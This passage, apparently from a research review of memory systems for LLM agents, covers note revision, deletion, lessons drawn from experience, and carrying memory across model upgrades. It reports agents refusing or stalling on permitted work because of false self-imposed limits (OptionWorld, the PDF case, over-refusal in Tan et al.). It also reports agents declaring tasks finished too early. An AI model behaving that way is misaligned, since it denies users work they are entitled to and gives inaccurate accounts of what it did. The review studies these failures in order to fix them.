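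Later systems have kept the tiers and the always-visible block. *EvoMemBench* (2026) describes one, MemoryOS, with short-term, mid-term and long-term personal memory. *MemBuilder* (2026) lists the user's identity, preferences, personality and relationships as the contents of its block, but not the agent's own persona. The model can replace outdated passages in the block.

### Revision

In Mem0, revision happens whenever the system writes. For each new fact, it retrieves the ten most similar stored facts and shows them to a language model, which chooses one of four operations:

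- add the new fact, if the store has nothing equivalent
- update an existing fact with further details
- delete an existing fact that the new one contradicts
- do nothing

Suppose the office's agent opens an ordinary PDF in October and the system records the success. If the store contains the note "I cannot read PDF files", the model should delete it. If the note instead explains that a password kept the agent from opening a PDF, both records can stay because they don't contradict each other. But the search gives the model only ten notes. If the false note isn't among them, the store keeps both it and the evidence against it.

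Recent systems still use the same operations. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), a language model manages the store by searching, creating, updating and deleting records. An update replaces a record's text and embedding but keeps its identifier, so the same identifier can refer to "cannot read PDFs" in March and "can read PDFs" in October. Unless the harness also keeps a log, nobody can find out what the agent believed before the update.

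Other designs avoid this loss. Chhikara and colleagues also built a version of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph, with people, places and things as nodes and the relationships between them as links. When new information conflicts with a link, the system marks the link as invalid instead of removing it. *MemBuilder* also keeps earlier versions of events. Keeping old information takes more space, and the retrieval step has to check for the invalid mark, or the old claim will return to the prompt.

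There is little evidence that automatic revision improves answers. Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested a mechanism that blends new information into a memory soon after the system retrieves it. On the LongMemEval benchmark's 78 questions about facts that had changed, the system scored 80.8% with the mechanism and 83.3% without it, a difference of two answers that could easily be chance. They attribute the lack of benefit to the benchmark, which they say avoids contradictions between sessions. But *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026), which also uses LongMemEval, describes these questions as testing values that changed across sessions.

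A plain file is the simplest store to revise, because a person or an agent can open it and change the line. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes memory files like CLAUDE.md as one way for an agent to manage its own memory, as agents do in MemGPT. But a file has no step that looks for related statements, so correcting a line in the memory index doesn't change a copy of the claim in the detailed notes. Some systems combine files with conflict checking. *Memanto* (2026), written by the system's developers, describes a store that adds a type and a time to each record, checks for conflicts and then copies memories into a Markdown file for the agent to read.

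### Deletion

A store that only grows becomes expensive to search and full of distractions. Rusu and colleagues tested whether a system can choose for itself what to forget. They converted the chats behind all 500 LongMemEval questions into a single graph with 27,021 nodes, each representing a person, event, preference or the like. They then scored every node:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × connections + 0.20 × age

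Recency halves every 90 days after the last access, and frequency reflects how often the system has used the node. Connections reflects how many links the node has, and the age term falls as later messages come in. The system deleted every node with a score below 0.10.

This removed 2,653 nodes, or 9.8% of the total. Accuracy measured by word overlap did not change, while the share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%. The margin of error for that change runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6, so forgetting did little damage. Crediting the scoring formula for this would require a comparison with deleting the same number of nodes at random. Accuracy was also low before the deletion, at 30.0% compared with 45.4% when each question had its own graph, and forgetting recovered none of the difference.

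The formula protects false notes in the same way the retrieval score does. The recency term alone keeps a node above 0.10 for about 163 days after its last use. The false note "I cannot read PDF files" would survive as long as the agent recalled it at least once every five months, while the record of a yearly task could disappear before the agent needed it again.

Researchers don't agree on how fast memories should fade. In *Generative Agents*, a memory's recency score halves in about 138 simulated hours, just under six days. Kerestecioglu and colleagues found that a half-life of about 29 days worked best for their software log, and suggest that the right value depends on the rhythm of the work.

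Deleting a statement may not remove its effects. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe deletion as an edit to what the system retrieves rather than a true erasure, and warn that a deleted record can survive in texts derived from it. If the office deletes the PDF note, a summary such as "the agent has trouble with attachments" will remain, without the record that would explain it.

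### Four formats compared

A memory store could record the event of 12 March in four ways. The token counts and scores in the table come from Chhikara and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini on ten long conversations, each with about 200 questions.

| Format | The event as stored | Tokens read per question | Correct | What it loses | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The whole transcript | 26,031 | 72.9% | Nothing, until it outgrows the window | Add a later statement; the old one stays |
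| Retrieved chunks | A passage around the error | About 512 | 61.0% | Anything outside the passage | The same, but a search may return only the old passage |
| Model-written notes | "The reader could not open a PDF." | 1,764 | 66.9% | Whatever the model left out | Edit or delete a sentence |
| Fixed-schema records | reader – failed to open – claim-4471.pdf | 3,616 | 68.4% | Whatever has no field | Change a field or mark the link invalid |

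(The last row is for the graph version of Mem0, which combines notes with records.)

Raw history was the most accurate but the slowest, with a median of 9.9 seconds per answer compared with 0.7 for notes. These timings exclude writing the notes, which takes at least one model call after every exchange, so notes save time overall when the agent consults them often. The conversations were short by current standards, since a context window of a million tokens could hold 38 of them.

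The comparison between notes and chunks was uneven. Chhikara and colleagues never retrieved more than two chunks, because they said more would cover the whole conversation. That is true of their largest chunks, which had 8,192 tokens, but the chunk size that performed best was 256 tokens. Seven chunks of that size would have matched the length of Mem0's notes.

Tests on LongMemEval favour the original text. In a comparison by Rusu and colleagues, a language model judged 45.4% of answers correct when they were based on graph records, and 53.6% when they were based on the five most similar chunks of raw text. The gap was widest for questions about something the assistant had said, at 60.7% for graph records and 91.1% for raw text. Kerestecioglu and colleagues proposed their own consolidation system but still found that the original messages did at least as well. The Mem0 test used conversations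 between two people, so it had no questions about an assistant's earlier replies.

Memory systems face a tradeoff between accuracy and ease of correction. Storing the original text preserves wording that later questions may depend on, but it also preserves any false sentences permanently. Notes are easy to correct, but whoever corrects one may need the original to know what happened. Keeping both, with a pointer from each note to its source, requires little more than extra disk space.

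### Is there a place for facts about the agent?

None of the main divisions in the 2026 surveys of memory separates facts about the agent from facts about the user or the world. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, sort systems by how they represent information, when they update it and how long it lasts. They cover only memory inside the model, not the external stores that agents use. An earlier survey they mention comes closer by distinguishing personal from system memory, although a system's records need not be about its abilities. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) divides the subject by operation into ingestion, revision, forgetting and retrieval.

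Ding and colleagues ask six questions about each stored item:

- What permits it to influence an action?
- Which users and tasks may draw on it?
- Can anyone revise it?
- Where did it come from?
- Is it possible to undo its effects?
- Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act?

The last question shows what is wrong with the PDF note. The note is evidence of one failure, but the agent treats it as a policy. Ding and colleagues list tools and credentials among the kinds of stored state but have no category for an agent's beliefs about its skills. They also found that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up.

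The systems themselves are similar. Rusu and colleagues' graph has nine types of node, including one for skills, but their instructions for filling the skills nodes concern the user's skills. *MemBuilder*'s other memories cover events and the people, places and concepts in the user's life. MemGPT stores the agent's persona in the same block as facts about the user, and the same functions edit both. OpenClaw gives the persona and identity their own files, but a capability claim can end up in any of the files.

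*Generative Agents* used the most specialised arrangement. At regular intervals, the system searched each character's memory stream for its core characteristics, its current occupation and its feelings about its recent progress. It condensed the results into a short self-description and reused that text in many prompts until the next update. An agent built this way could revise its self-description from experience without anyone editing a file. But the search uses the same score as any other retrieval, so a false note that the agent often recalls would be among the most likely to end up in the self-description.

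## How does experience become a belief about ability?

The note "I cannot read PDF files" is a general conclusion from one failed call. Agents often draw such conclusions because many developers have them write lessons from their work for later sessions. Most lessons are advice about a task, such as which tool to call first, and researchers have mostly tested this advice. Only some lessons are claims about what the agent can do.

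### Writing a lesson

Many of these systems build on *Reflexion*, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. When an agent learns that it failed a task, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries the same task again with the reflection in its prompt. The retry also tests the reflection, since an agent that blamed the wrong step will probably fail again and can then write a better reflection.

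*ExpeL* (Zhao et al., 2024) uses such retries to collect failed and successful attempts at the same task. A model compares the attempts and writes rules to use on other tasks. The comparison helps to show why an attempt succeeded, because a step that appears only in the successful attempt may be the cause.

An agent at work usually gets only one attempt at a task, so it can't compare attempts. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. After each task, a model receives the task description, the record of what the agent did and whether it succeeded. The model writes an analysis of why the agent succeeded or failed, and a guideline for what to do and when. One such guideline is to look up meeting attendees' email addresses in the contacts app before writing to them. When a new task arrives,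 another model picks the 20 most relevant guidelines and the harness adds them to the system prompt.

Allard and colleagues tested the method on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps. An agent running on GPT-5-mini collected lessons from 244 tasks. It then made three attempts at each of 76 new tasks, which used the same apps but different contacts, files and events. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

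| Lessons in the prompt | Execution tasks | Search tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| From failures and successes | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| From failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| From successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |

Lessons from failure helped most with searching. Allard and colleagues think these lessons steered the agent away from search strategies that don't work. Lessons from success helped slightly more with carrying out tasks, but the agent did worse at searching with them than with no lessons. There were only 28 search tasks, so the 14.3-point gain from failure lessons amounts to four tasks, and some of it could be chance. The test measured how many tasks the agent completed, not what it believed it could do.

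### Lessons that stay in view

Lessons from failure can also do harm. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this with ACE, a system that keeps a growing playbook of advice in the agent's context window. ACE built its playbook on 50 tasks, and the researchers scored it on 50 others, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

On WebShop, a benchmark of online shopping tasks, removing the lessons about failures from the playbook raised the average reward from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, where the agent works through recorded websites, it raised the average share of steps completed from 0.562 to 0.643. The full playbook was still much better than no memory, which scored 0.186 on WebShop and 0.421 on Mind2Web Replay. Reflexion's stored reflections scored 0.295 and 0.531.

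A lesson such as "broaden the query after repeated empty searches" is useful only when searches keep coming back empty. If it is always in the prompt, the agent has to judge at every step whether it applies. In one WebShop task, an agent with three such rules in its prompt found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

Ji and colleagues built Sentry, a system that keeps the lessons out of the prompt until they are needed. It monitors the agent's recent steps and, when it detects a failure such as a loop, adds at most five matching lessons. To test the effect of timing, the researchers kept Sentry running but also put the whole playbook of lessons permanently in the prompt. Reward on WebShop fell from 0.364 to 0.296, and completion on Mind2Web Replay fell from 0.651 to 0.599. The longer prompt may explain part of the drop.

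The results on Gaia2 don't necessarily conflict with these. Allard's system selects lessons for each task and states when each one applies, whereas ACE shows the agent everything it has learned. But the two studies also used different models and benchmarks, so we can't tell which difference matters. Ji and colleagues argue that the start of a task is still too early to choose lessons, because nobody knows yet which failures will occur. The search results suggest that some lessons from failure can be chosen that early.

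After Sentry helps an agent with a problem such as a loop, it monitors the next ten steps and saves a lesson only if the agent recovers. The playbook therefore contains ways to recover from problems, rather than reports that something failed. Without this check, the reward on WebShop fell by 27%, and the score on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, fell by 13%. In the insurance office, a system like this would have saved nothing about the PDF unless the agent had found a way to open it.

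### From one failed call to a general claim

The office's false note could have come about in four steps.

1. On 12 March, a call to the document reader failed because claim-4471.pdf needed a password.
2. Model A guessed the cause. When it went over the conversation to write its notes, it saw only its own reply to the customer, "I couldn't open your file", and supposed that the reader might not support PDFs.
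3. Model A condensed this guess into "I cannot read PDF files". The sentence left out the date, the file and the word "might", and it was about the agent instead of the reader.
4. Later sessions read the sentence as a fact.

The cause of a success or failure is hard to guess even with the full record. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record labelled only "success" or "failure" doesn't show which of the agent's many actions caused the outcome. The researchers collected 355 runs in which an agent with a memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without one. A language model then compared each failed run with a successful one to look for the cause.

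The judge traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. In 70 of these the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was sound but did not apply to the task. In the other 73, the agent misused a sound lesson or overlooked a better one. The remaining 171 failures had no visible link to memory, which is unsurprising because agents sometimes fail tasks they have solved before. These counts are approximate because the judge had to rely on the reasoning the agents wrote down.

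Success can produce wrong lessons too. In a simulated household, one task was to look at an object under a lamp. ExpeL, which in this test learned only from successful runs, wrote a rule that the object could lie beside the lit lamp. But in one of the runs it drew the rule from, a pencil had lain beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked it up. A later agent followed the rule, left a vase on the desk and declared the task done. This lesson was about how the simulation worked, but a belief about ability, such as "I can fix this kind of bug", could go wrong in the same way if the agent credits the wrong step for its success.

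### How claims lose their qualifications

In step three, consolidation removes the word "might". Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using the AuthMem-Bench benchmark. It tests claims about users and their business, not about what an agent can do.

The researchers inserted claims that the user never endorsed into customer-service conversations. For example, a tool result might include the sentence "A third-party report says the user's home city is Asterhaven." A model then read the conversation and wrote lasting notes. It could leave the claim out, keep it with its qualification, or write "The user's home city is Asterhaven" as though the user had said so.

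Zhan and colleagues combined seven sets of note-writing instructions with seven models and ran each combination on 350 conversations. They adapted five of the sets from four memory systems (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta) and wrote the other two. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims lost their qualification, and the remaining combination left out all 350 claims. The table averages over the models, and its last column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

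| Instructions | Claim left out | Kept with qualification | Kept without qualification | Share of kept claims that lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 66.1% | 17.9% | 16.0% | 47% |
| Mem0, additive version | 65.8% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 66.8% | 9.3% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Letta | 69.8% | 8.2% | 22.0% | 73% |
| Researchers' minimal version | 74.7% | 3.7% | 21.6% | 85% |
| Mem0, classic version | 92.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% | 95% |
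| Researchers' Mem0-style version | 82.9% | 0.7% | 16.4% | 96% |
| **Average** | **74.0%** | **8.2%** | **17.8%** | **68%** |

The models usually left out unendorsed claims, which does no harm if the claim is a bad guess. When they kept one, they dropped its qualification about two-thirds of the time. The wording of the instructions probably explains part of the variation. The models dropped qualifications least often with LangMem's instructions, which ask for a caveat on uncertain or reported information, and most often with the researchers' Mem0-style instructions, which say not to record where a claim came from. These figures come from testing the instructions in a shared setup, not the full products, which have other components.

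GPT-5.5 removed the qualification from 5.2% of all the claims, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30.4%. GPT-5.5's rate was low mainly because it left out nearly nine in ten claims.

In a further test, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and told the models to store it. The models kept 83.5% of the claims, and 55.8% of all claims were stored without their qualification. When an added paragraph of instructions also asked for the speaker and any uncertainty, the share stored without their qualification fell to 9.9%, a drop of over four fifths. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst model in the main test, made only two errors in 350 cases. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is in the models, because some errors remained, but the large drop seems more encouraging than that.

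Keeping the qualification in a note's wording was not enough to stop agents from acting on the claim later. Zhan and colleagues gave agents a request that left out a detail, such as the user's home city, and a note that supplied it. When the note had no qualification, agents acted on the detail in about half of all cases, whether or not the user had ever confirmed it. When the note said that the claim came from a third party, they still did so 40.5% of the time. Adding a label such as "Unendorsed" to the unqualified note, along with a rule for what the label permits, reduced this to 5.8%. By analogy, a note that "the reader might not support PDFs" could still lead some agents to refuse a PDF unless the harness also included a rule for handling uncertain notes.

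Other researchers have studied an agent's general tendency to repeat what its records contain, which Xiong and colleagues (2025) call experience-following. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that shows nearly the whole sequence from failing at a task to obeying a record of that failure. An agent running on Qwen3.8-Max was managing a simulated person's affairs. On day 19, an office rejected its request for a rent review because the evidence did not match the required procedure. The agent guessed that another record was missing and saved an instruction to try again once that record arrived. On day 24, it reported that it was not retrying because the record had not come, although the office had never asked for one. The agent's false belief was about a condition for acting, not about its own skill.

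### Why "I cannot" is hard to disprove

An agent that wrongly believes it cannot do a task is less likely to try it, and so less likely to discover the mistake, than one that wrongly believes it can. This argument is based on how agents work, and its strength depends on how often they act against their own notes.

Suppose an agent ignores a false "I cannot" with probability *q* each time a suitable task comes up, and succeeds with probability *p* when it tries. If the chances stay the same each time, the average number of tasks before a success contradicts the note is

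1 / (*q* × *p*)

For a false "I can", the agent always tries. If *v* is the probability that someone or something notices a failure, the average number of tasks before a noticed failure is

1 / (*v* × (1 − *p*))

The asymmetry disappears if agents often ignore what their notes say about their limits, or if nobody notices their failures.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives one estimate of *q*, though for permission rather than ability. They ran Qwen3-Max ten times in each of six situations where the agent was allowed to contact someone, but gave it a note saying it was not. The agent made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 runs with the false note, in 8 of 60 when the researchers reworded the note without changing its meaning, and in all 60 when they corrected it.

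If an agent treated "I cannot read PDF files" in the same way, *q* would be 5/60, or about 0.08. If the agent could in fact open 95% of PDFs, the office would need to receive about 13 of them, on average, before a success contradicted the note. If an agent wrongly believed it could read PDFs but failed with 95% of them, it would need only about two to find a contradiction, even if half of its failures went unnoticed. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers supplied the false note themselves and each run lasted for a single interaction, so they did not observe how long an agent would go on obeying a note of its own. A later message can also outweigh a false note. When the researchers reordered the records and told the agent explicitly that a temporary wait was over, it began to make inquiries again, even though the false note was still there.

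Overconfidence can also lead to underconfidence. When an overconfident agent fails, it writes a lesson about the failure. If the lesson is too broad, the agent will wrongly believe it cannot do things that it can, and this error is harder to correct than overconfidence. An agent that began by overestimating itself could gradually fill its memory with false limits in this way. This, too, is an inference, not a measured result.

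The main OptionWorld benchmark offers partial evidence of how often agents limit themselves. Six agents each worked through eight simulated 60-day lives three times. They had to notice and resolve problems such as a bank taking a payment it should have paused. Zhang and colleagues classified 1,936 failures by main cause and attributed 18.9% to the agent imposing a restriction that the task did not contain. That is about one in ten of all the problems the agents faced, including those they solved.

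The share of failures involving an unsupported reason to wait or stop ranged from 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 29.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. Astra ran in a different harness from the other five models, which may explain part of its low share. The count includes unsupported reasons whether or not the agent had saved them in its notes. It also includes mistakes about rules and procedures, such as treating a ban on making a commitment as a ban on asking questions, so it isn't a rate of false beliefs about ability.

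Memory can also make agents more cautious in general. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions, half of which had no valid answer, for example because they rested on a false premise. The right response to these was to decline or ask for clarification. The researchers tried four memory systems, including ExpeL, each with lessons from 200 practice questions.

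Memory raised the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions by 11.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.9 for Qwen3-235B, averaged over the four systems and two sets of questions. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2.1 and 2.5 points, respectively. The gain may justify the loss for DeepSeek, but for Qwen the two were almost equal.

Accuracy on answerable questions fell further when the prompt also contained advice about caution written by people. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 51.0% of the answerable questions correctly with neither memory nor advice, 44.7% with the advice alone and 38.0% with the advice and ExpeL's lessons. Tan and colleagues consider this consistent with refusing too often, although wrong answers also lower accuracy. Lessons from one set of questions often made agents more cautious on another set without improving their overall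 score. The study is about whether a question has an answer, not whether the agent has a skill, but an agent may similarly apply a lesson such as "be careful with attachments" far beyond the files that prompted it.

### Linking a lesson to its source

One remedy is to keep the original record so the agent can check a lesson against it. Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, which does this with three linked layers. The top layer holds short lessons, each of which includes when it applies and whether it came from a successful or failed run. Each lesson links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of the run. Lee and colleagues prompt the agent to open these sources when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

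Such a check can correct an agent's false belief that it cannot do something. In PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, one lesson recommended a procedure and another, drawn from a failed run, wrongly ruled it out. An agent that had only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed. The agent with WikiTrace opened the record of a successful run, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task.

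The researchers measured harm by counting how often an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with memory on tasks it usually solved without it. The failure rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. When run again without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of these tasks because of ordinary variation between runs, so even the unlinked lessons prevented more failures on them than they caused. Average scores over eight sets of tasks rose from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with the lessons and 90.2 with WikiTrace, which cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone.

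Links helped less consistently with lessons from failure, the kind most likely to contain a false "cannot". When memory held only lessons from failure, WikiTrace lowered the rate of harm from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. These lessons were still worth keeping, because on both benchmarks agents scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and highest with both.

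Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to the agent's access to the records, but the agent with WikiTrace also received the instruction to check doubtful lessons. It did better than the agent with only the lessons even in runs where it opened no records, and in those runs it reported using fewer lessons. The instruction may therefore have helped by making the agent more selective. A test that gave both agents the same warning would show how much the records contribute.

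A link also can't show the cause of a failure if the log doesn't record it. If the log from 12 March includes the message about the password, an agent that opens it will see that the note is wrong. If it includes only "file could not be opened", the agent learns that the claim rests on a single failure, which is still a good reason to try again. If the harness has deleted the log, as Claude Code does with old transcripts, the link no longer works.

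The benchmarks assigned the agent tasks that it had no option to decline. Opening the records helped most after something had gone wrong or the agent had come to doubt a lesson. In those cases, WikiTrace scored 10.4 points higher than the lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher at other times. An agent that turns down a PDF because of its note never runs into such a problem, so it would need an instruction in its harness to open the record before refusing.

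## What happens to old notes when the model is replaced?

When the insurance office replaced Model A with Model B, it left Model A's notes in place. Developers release new models every few months, so a memory store kept for years will usually pass from one model to another. The new model starts with its predecessor's notes, some of which are about the predecessor.

Model A's old notes can cause problems for Model B in two ways. First, a note may leave out something Model B needs. "North office letters: apply the usual fix" may still be good advice, but Model B can't follow it without a record of what the usual fix was. Second, a note may be clear but no longer true. "I lose track of claims longer than 100 pages" described a limitation of Model A that Model B may not have.

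### A weakness that the next model lacked

Anthropic has documented a case in which an assumption about a model became false after the model was replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, which developers called "context anxiety".

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed the same habit in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model came out in September 2025. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left work incomplete even when it had plenty of room left in its context window. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop it from wrapping up early. The model also behaved normally when Cognition switched on a context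 window of a million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. This suggests that the model finished early because of its estimate of the remaining room, rather than the amount of text it had read. Cognition gives no figures for the comparison.

Anthropic first tried compaction, in which the harness summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent carries on. It found that this was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so it added context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem, but they made each run slower and more complicated and used more tokens.

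When Anthropic later ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the early finishing was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". The Anthropic engineer who removed the resets wrote, a little more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Without the resets, the agents worked through a whole software project in one continuous session, with compaction whenever the text grew too long.

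This is a developer's report on its own models, and it does not include success rates for Opus 4.5 with and without the resets. Anthropic repeats the account in *Agent Harness Design* (2026) and *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). The second post promotes a service in which Anthropic maintains customers' harnesses, so the company has a commercial reason to stress how quickly other people's harnesses go out of date. Cognition's report independently supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 had the weakness, but not the claim that Opus 4.5 lacked it.

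The outdated assumption was also in software, not in a note. The agent never read a sentence such as "I stop too early", and it couldn't ignore the reset as it might ignore a note, because the harness would have cleared the window whatever the agent believed about itself. Still, the assumption behind a reset is as hard to disprove as a note that falsely says "I cannot". Resets keep the agent away from the end of its window, so ordinary runs with resets can't show that the weakness has gone.

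### One upgrade, several outcomes

Anthropic's engineers then questioned the rest of the harness, reasoning that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". They first removed many components at once. Performance dropped, and it was hard to tell which components had mattered, so they began removing one at a time.

With Claude Opus 4.6, only some parts of the old harness were still useful. The harness had divided each project into sprints, in which the agent built one feature at a time, but Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without them. A separate planning agent was still worth keeping, because without it the main agent started building at once and produced a less ambitious program. A third agent, which tested the finished work, was still useful on the hardest parts of a project but a waste of money on tasks that the new model could do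 reliably alone. A note such as "Have someone else test my work" could therefore become false for all but hard tasks.

A new model can bring new weaknesses too. Cognition rebuilt Devin because Sonnet 4.5 behaved in ways the company had not noticed in earlier models, including a habit of stopping early. If an earlier model had written "I keep working until the job is finished", the note would have been false of Sonnet 4.5. Notes can also come to overstate an agent's abilities when an operator moves some work to a cheaper, weaker model.

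Most outdated assumptions of this kind waste time or money, but some could weaken security. For example, a developer can limit what a password gives access to, in case an attacker might trick an agent into misusing it. Anthropic points out that this relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with limited access, which becomes less safe as the model improves. Its engineers therefore moved the credentials where the agent's code could not reach them.

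### Can the new model use the notes?

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well one model can use another's memory. They wrote 48 artificial work histories with 160 questions each. The questions covered things like a project's deadline, changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so a model couldn't have learned them in training or guessed them. None of the questions were about an agent's abilities.

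The two models were small, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Each converted every history into two of the storage formats compared earlier, free-form notes and records with fixed fields. Each then answered questions from its own memory and from the other model's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model read | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Notes by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
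| Notes by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed-field records by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-field records by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| The full original history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

Goyal and Ray measure how much performance survives when model *B* takes over memory from model *A*:

retained performance = (*x* − *c*) / (*y* − *c*)

Here *x* is *B*'s accuracy with *A*'s memory, *y* is *B*'s accuracy with memory it wrote itself, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, which is practically zero in this test. When Qwen takes over Llama's notes, the result is 33.9/47.2, or about 0.72. Qwen loses 13.28 percentage points, or 28% of its accuracy with its own notes. When Llama takes over Qwen's notes, the result is 47.5/37.6, or about 1.26, because Llama scores 9.91 points higher than with its own notes.

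Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray predicted that changing the model would lower the notes' retained performance by more than five points on average. The average did not fall that far, because the loss in one direction cancelled the gain in the other. An operator who looked only at the average would conclude that the two sets of notes were interchangeable.

Accuracy depended much more on which model wrote the notes than on which model read them. Models answered 34% to 38% of questions correctly with Llama's notes and about 47% with Qwen's, whichever model read them. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes preserved 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's only 64.5%, although Llama's took up more space. Having the new model rewrite the notes in its own style did not raise accuracy, so the main problem was missing information, not unfamiliar wording. Wording may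 still have had some effect, because Qwen was much better than Llama at answering from the full history but slightly worse at answering from Llama's notes.

Anthropic describes how two of its models kept notes while playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town. It had written 31 files, two of which were almost identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. By the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three badges and kept its notes in 10 well-organised files. These are single examples, but they suggest that a better model will often inherit worse notes than it would have written.

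Records with fixed fields were almost unaffected by a change of author, with accuracy shifting by 0.04 percentage points on average. The test favoured these records because Goyal and Ray designed the fields around the kinds of event in the histories. The models also searched the records and the notes in different ways, so the format alone may not explain the high scores. If no field covers what an agent can do, the records won't pass that information to the next model.

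### Repairing inherited notes

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes for the new model. They counted a repair as successful if the model then reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with freshly written notes.

When the new model rewrote the old notes with no other source, it failed for all 48 histories, both when Llama replaced Qwen and when Qwen replaced Llama, because it could not restore what the old model had left out. Llama's failure is surprising because it had done better with Qwen's unedited notes than with its own. The rewriting probably damaged Qwen's notes. In a related test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of the notes it rewrote.

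When Qwen was the new model and had the original history, it succeeded for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama succeeded for none because it always reached its output limit before finishing. Keeping the history therefore makes repair possible, but only if the new model can process it.

An upgrade can also prevent the agent from finding its notes. Replacing the language model does not affect the search index, but teams sometimes replace the embedding model. In a separate test on stored passages of the original histories, Goyal and Ray replaced one version of an embedding model with the next. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% when they re-embedded every passage, but only to 47.5% when they re-embedded half. Both versions produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so the software reported no error when it compared old embeddings with new ones.

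### Notes that help a different model

Other researchers have asked whether one model's notes help another complete tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write general lessons from their work, then gave those lessons to agents working on other coding benchmarks. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had an agent attempt each of 97 simulated conversations with bank customers four times. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. The researchers then gave each of the two models the other's finished rules. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

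| Model using the notes | No notes | Another model's notes | Its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (coding) | 51.5% | 51.8% from DeepSeek V3.2; 52.8% from Qwen3-Coder | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (coding) | 48.6% | 50.1% from GPT-5-mini | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder (coding) | 40.2% | 41.3% from GPT-5-mini | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large (banking) | 6.4% | 28.9% from Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (banking) | 24.8% | 31.4% from Mistral Large | 39.7% |

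In every row, another model's notes were better than none. Even stronger models gained from weaker models' notes. The clearest case was Claude Sonnet 5, which improved by 6.6 points (margin of error 1.8 to 11.9) with rules from a model that solves about a quarter as many tasks without help. Gains on coding tasks were much smaller, between 0.3 and 1.5 points, and did not occur on every benchmark. For example, GPT-5-mini fell from 62.3% to 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder's notes.

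In the banking experiment, Mistral Large wrote its rules after seeing the correct actions, and Sonnet 5 used them on the same 97 tasks. The result shows that one model can apply a rule that another wrote, but not that Mistral Large, the weaker model, discovered anything by itself. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, which is another reason to treat the result with caution.

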